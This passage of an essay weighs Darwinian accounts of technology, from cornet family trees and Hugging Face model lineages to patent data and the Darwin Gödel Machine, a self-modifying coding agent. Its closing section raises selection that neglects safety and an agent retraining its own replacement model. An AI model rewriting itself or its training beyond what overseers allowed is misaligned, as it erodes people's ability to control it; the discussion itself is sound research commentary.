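Ziman's own reply is better. He argues that foresight narrows the range of designs people try but still leaves a vast number that might or might not work, so people have to test them. Blindness is then a matter of degree. People may have made stone axes more blindly than they now design drugs, and Ziman wanted historians to find out whether they did.

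Another objection is that animal lineages mostly branch, while lineages of machines constantly merge. Arthur's example is the laser printer, which Gary Starkweather developed at Xerox in the early 1970s by having a computer steer a laser beam across the drum of a photocopier. Ziman remarks that the ancestry of a computer chip would look more like a neural net than a tree. The usual answer is that living things merge too, as Margulis's cells did. Some bacteria also share genes, though Arthur thinks such cases are much rarer in biology than in technology. Selection can also work without a tree, as long as new things resemble the things they came from. Merging is a bigger problem for Butler's claim about lineages, because nobody can trace a machine with a dozen parents back to a single ancestor such as the lever, or assign it to one genus.

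It is also unclear what gets copied. The pipe-makers in Butler's footnote presumably copied pipes, but a modern factory works from drawings, and Mokyr would say that know-how is what passes from one generation to the next. Ziman points out that somebody could build a working penny-farthing from an old photograph. The philosopher Tim Lewens argues that there is no robust account of how artefacts reproduce, and so no clear sense in which they inherit anything. MacIntyre (2015) defends the evolutionary view against him in a doctoral thesis. One possible defence is that Darwin did not know about genes, and it was enough for him to see that offspring resemble their parents. But Darwin was always talking about organisms, whereas a theorist who follows artefacts in one chapter and ideas in the next can make almost any history look like evolution. Theorists therefore have to keep to the same unit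 throughout their answer to a given question.

Even a consistent theory might explain nothing. Mokyr warns that matching terms from biology with terms from economics could be "a clever but sterile exercise", which is close to Mitchell's complaint about Kelly. Brey accepts that the natural explanation for a pan's curved handle is that its designer wanted it to be easy to hold. He reserves evolutionary explanations for larger-scale technological changes, which no single designer controls. Ziman lists many patterns of this kind that technology shares with life, including useless leftovers, extinctions, arms races and convergence. He also recognises that many complex systems might share these patterns, in which case they would reveal little about machines in particular.

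The analogy is most useful when it leads to a prediction that could be wrong. For example, if machines descend from one another, their ancestry should explain some features that their function does not. The knob on Butler's pipe was a small test of this prediction.

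## What do studies of technological change show?

The knob on Butler's pipe was a single clue to descent. Biologists reconstruct the family trees of species from many such clues, and some researchers now apply the same methods to artefacts.

### Descent and borrowing

To infer a family tree, a researcher lists the traits of each object and looks for the tree that explains them with the fewest changes. On early cornets, which are brass instruments like small trumpets, the bell (the flared end) sits to the right of the valves, and on many later ones it sits to the left. If two later models have the bell on the left, it is simpler to suppose that both descend from one design in which a maker moved it, because that requires one change, while two makers moving it separately requires two. Each new trait that objects share is a similar clue, and a computer searches for the tree that needs the fewest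 changes overall. Researchers can also measure how much each pair of objects differs and build the tree from those distances.

These methods work well when traits pass only from parent to offspring, but cornet makers copied one another. Around 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell to the left, which gave players a better grip, and British makers soon adopted the change. By the 1860s makers were also putting the new bell on cheaper cornets that still had an older type of valve. The bell and valves of these cornets came from different ancestors. A tree can't show both lines of descent, so it will either put the cornet on the wrong branch or imply that somebody invented the left-hand bell twice.

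Niles Eldredge, the palaeontologist whose work on cornets Kelly used, first drew their history as a tree of 36 instruments, using 17 traits. According to *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, he wanted to show how badly a tree fitted the instruments. In 2007 he and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets, which Kelly reprinted in *What Technology Wants*. They computed two trees by different methods and a network whose branches could rejoin. They then drew the network's cross-links onto one of the trees, keeping only the links that the other tree analysis supported with at least one trait.

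The writer of the post doubts that anyone else could repeat this procedure. There is little doubt about the borrowing, because surviving cornets document it, but the exact network may depend on choices that Tëmkin and Eldredge made. The same paper also covers the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument. Tëmkin and Eldredge drew its history as a tree, though a later analysis treated it as a network.

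The psychologists Gray, Greenhill and Ross agree that cultural history is often far from tree-like, but add that biological history is too. They also argue that descent with modification doesn't require anything like a meme. The evidence from cornets supports Butler's claim that machines derive from earlier machines, but not his hope of tracing them back to a single ancestor.

AI models make a better test case in one respect, because developers often record the parentage. Many developers take somebody else's model and train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. The new model starts with its parent's internal numbers, and training changes some of them, so it inherits far more directly than a steam engine does. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers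 share them. One family, which begins with a language model from IBM, has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model had eighteen children, only two of which had children of their own.

Laufer and colleagues treated the labels on each model, such as its licence, language and task, as a stand-in for DNA. They measured how similar models' labels were, giving more weight to rarer terms. Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, as Butler's first claim would predict. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is not what random mutation would produce. If each child changed ten of its parent's hundred traits at random, it would still share ninety with the parent, but two children would share only about eighty-one with each other, because their changes would mostly affect different traits. The siblings on Hugging Face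 must mostly have changed in the same direction.

The individual labels show this too. Among about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models, 15% had different licences, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to more permissive ones. Some of the changes may have broken the parent's licence terms. Models also tended to go from supporting many languages to only English, and their documentation shrank by about half from parent to child.

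Hugging Face hosts unpopular models as well as popular ones, so this drift probably reflects developers' choices about what to make more than which models users keep. In Darwin's terms, it is directed variation, which Butler described in 1865 when he wrote that people add to their limbs by forethought.

The labels are a poor substitute for DNA, however. They describe a model from the outside, and fine-tuning software fills in some of the documentation automatically, so two siblings may look alike partly because the same program wrote their descriptions. Laufer and colleagues also left out merged models, which combine two or more parents, to get a tree they could analyse. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent, but the study can't show how well a tree fits AI models because it excludes the cases that don't fit. If merging becomes more common, Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly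 all the models could end up in one connected network, much like the cornets.

Some lineages of models on Hugging Face had already reached nearly forty generations within a few years. That is not enough to support Butler's claim that machines change far faster than organisms, because laboratory fruit flies go through forty generations in less than two years without becoming a new species. A fair test would also have to compare the amount of change, and there is no obvious way to compare a change in a model's licence with a change in an insect's wing.

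### New combinations

Butler said little in 1863 about where new variants come from. Arthur argues that people create them by combining existing technologies. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, looked for evidence of this in American patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. It has about 161,000 codes, some as specific as the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. Youn and colleagues counted a patent as a new combination if no earlier patent had exactly the same set of codes.

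Of the patents studied, 77% had at least two codes. Nearly half had only one in the nineteenth century, but only about 12% did by the end of the period. Roughly 60% of new patents introduced a new combination of codes and 40% reused an old one, a ratio that stayed about the same for almost two centuries. New codes, however, appeared much more slowly after about 1870. This pattern fits Arthur's view that most novelty comes from rearranging what people already have.

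The 40% of patents that repeat an earlier combination also matter, because there are vastly more possible combinations than patents, and inventors who combined technologies at random would hardly ever hit on the same set twice. Inventors also tend to combine related technologies. In about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes come from the same broad class, and even for recombinant DNA, a famous breakthrough, 20 of the patent's 24 codes come from one class. Inventors evidently don't search blindly, although selection may explain some of the pattern, since people seldom patent a combination that fails.

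The figures depend on how the patent office classifies inventions. It uses so many narrow codes that a modest improvement can count as a new combination, so 60% may overstate real novelty. Examiners may take years to recognise that a technology deserves its own code, and they then apply the code to older patents too, which could make recent decades look less original than they were. Youn and colleagues conclude that tinkering and gradual refinement remain very important. Patents also don't show whether anybody used an invention, so the study provides almost no evidence about human selection.

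In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) tested whether combination and selection together could build complicated devices from simple ones. The devices in their simulation were logic circuits, which turn one set of ones and zeros into another.

1. The program starts with a single component, a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Any logic circuit can be built from enough of these gates.
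2. It takes between two and twelve components at random and wires them together at random.
3. It compares the result with a list of needs, which are useful functions such as adding two numbers.
4. If the new circuit comes closer to meeting a need than any existing one, or does the same job more cheaply, the program keeps it and puts it in place of the old one wherever that was in use.
5. The new circuit becomes a component, and the program goes back to the second step.

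Within 250,000 steps, the program had produced circuits that could add two four-bit numbers. Given a shorter list of needs, all useful for addition, it produced an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10<sup>177,554</sup> possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs as that adder, so random wiring alone would never have found it. The program succeeded by keeping circuits that partly worked. For example, one circuit got two of the three digits right when adding two-bit numbers, and a later circuit added the parts that corrected the third.

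The intermediate needs were essential. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder, which adds two digits and a carried digit, from the short list, the program failed to find even a two-bit adder in a million steps. The program also did worse when they replaced the useful functions with arbitrary ones, because arbitrary functions don't build on one another. The simulation therefore shows that blind variation can produce complicated devices when there are uses for the simpler devices leading up to them. Arthur and Polak supplied those uses. In real economies people's needs might supply them, but historians would have to establish that.

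The simulation also produced leftovers like the knob on Butler's pipe. One four-bit adder contained an entire three-bit adder that wasn't connected to anything. Versions with fewer parts usually replaced such circuits eventually, which fits Butler's view that useless parts don't last long in machines.

Arthur and Polak's simulation relies heavily on selection, and differs from Darwin's theory mainly in that each new circuit can have many parents. They accept that real inventors rarely combine parts at random, and Arthur (2016) later described random combination as only one option in the procedure.

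### Improvement without understanding

Real inventors fall somewhere between random wiring and complete foresight. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment in which Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested how much understanding people need to improve a device. They gave French university students a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The students tried to make the wheel go faster by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes.

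Each student had five tries. The next student in the chain then saw the last two arrangements, with their speeds, and also had five tries. The researchers ran fourteen chains of five students and paid the students partly according to how well the next person did. After their tries, the students answered ten questions about which of two wheels would reach the bottom first. A wheel picks up speed more easily when its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is in the right place.

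The wheels' average speed on a student's last try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to about 146 for the fifth, close to the best possible speed of about 154. Scores on the questions testing the students' understanding of the wheels didn't improve, averaging 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

In another fourteen chains, students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. These wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and they narrowed what the next student tried. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the axle mostly built balanced wheels. They came to understand the effect of the weights' distance from the axle better, but the effect of the centre of mass worse.

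This is good evidence that people can improve a machine by keeping what works, much as a breeder can improve sheep without knowing genetics. That is the part of Butler's second claim that is easiest to doubt. But the variation wasn't blind. Olivier Morin, a researcher who took no part in the study, told Scientific American that "learners do not tinker at random", and noted that the students avoided arrangements that made the wheel worse in every way. The students were also aiming for a faster wheel, which they could do without knowing how to make one.

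The task was easier than most engineering, too. Only two properties of the wheel mattered, every try produced an exact score within a minute, and a bad arrangement wasted only one turn. A shipbuilder who relied on failures that frequent would run out of money, which is one reason engineers use theory. The experiment shows that selection can work without understanding in a simple case, but it doesn't show how often technologies have had to develop that way.

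### Machines that revise machines

In all these studies people either made the changes or wrote a program to make them at random. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a program that changes itself. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead.

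The system evolves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a surrounding program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It starts with one simple agent in an archive. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have had few children. The parent goes through the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy, first on ten tasks and then on more if it does well. Any copy that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

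After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. The first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for instance, to edit files more precisely and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

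Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. The other had no archive, and each new agent came from the latest one that still worked, so one bad change held back everything after it. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only the current best would have discarded them.

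The improvements carried over to a new test and a new language model, which suggests that the agents had not merely adapted to the tests that selected them. The best agent from SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, against 19% for the original agent with the same model. The starting agent was deliberately bare, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the best one only matched a good open-source agent that people had designed. Still, this is a real case of a program making useful changes to its own code.

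This experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears on Butler's condition that machines reproduce only through people. People supplied the language model, which did the reasoning and never changed. They also chose the tests and the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive, and they paid for the computers. The agents rewrote only the program around the model, which resembles a craftsman improving his tools more than the reproduction Butler was asking about.

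The experiment also provides no evidence that machines will become supreme. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour. But they warned that if the tests left out something people care about, such as safety, repeated selection could make the problem worse. That would be the kind of failure in human selection that Butler had in mind when he wrote that people make mistakes about what to keep.

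Later systems have changed more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions a further successor, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. An agent would come closest to reproduction in Butler's sense by rewriting its own training script and training a new language model to replace the one it runs on, a step that Zhang and colleagues left for future work.
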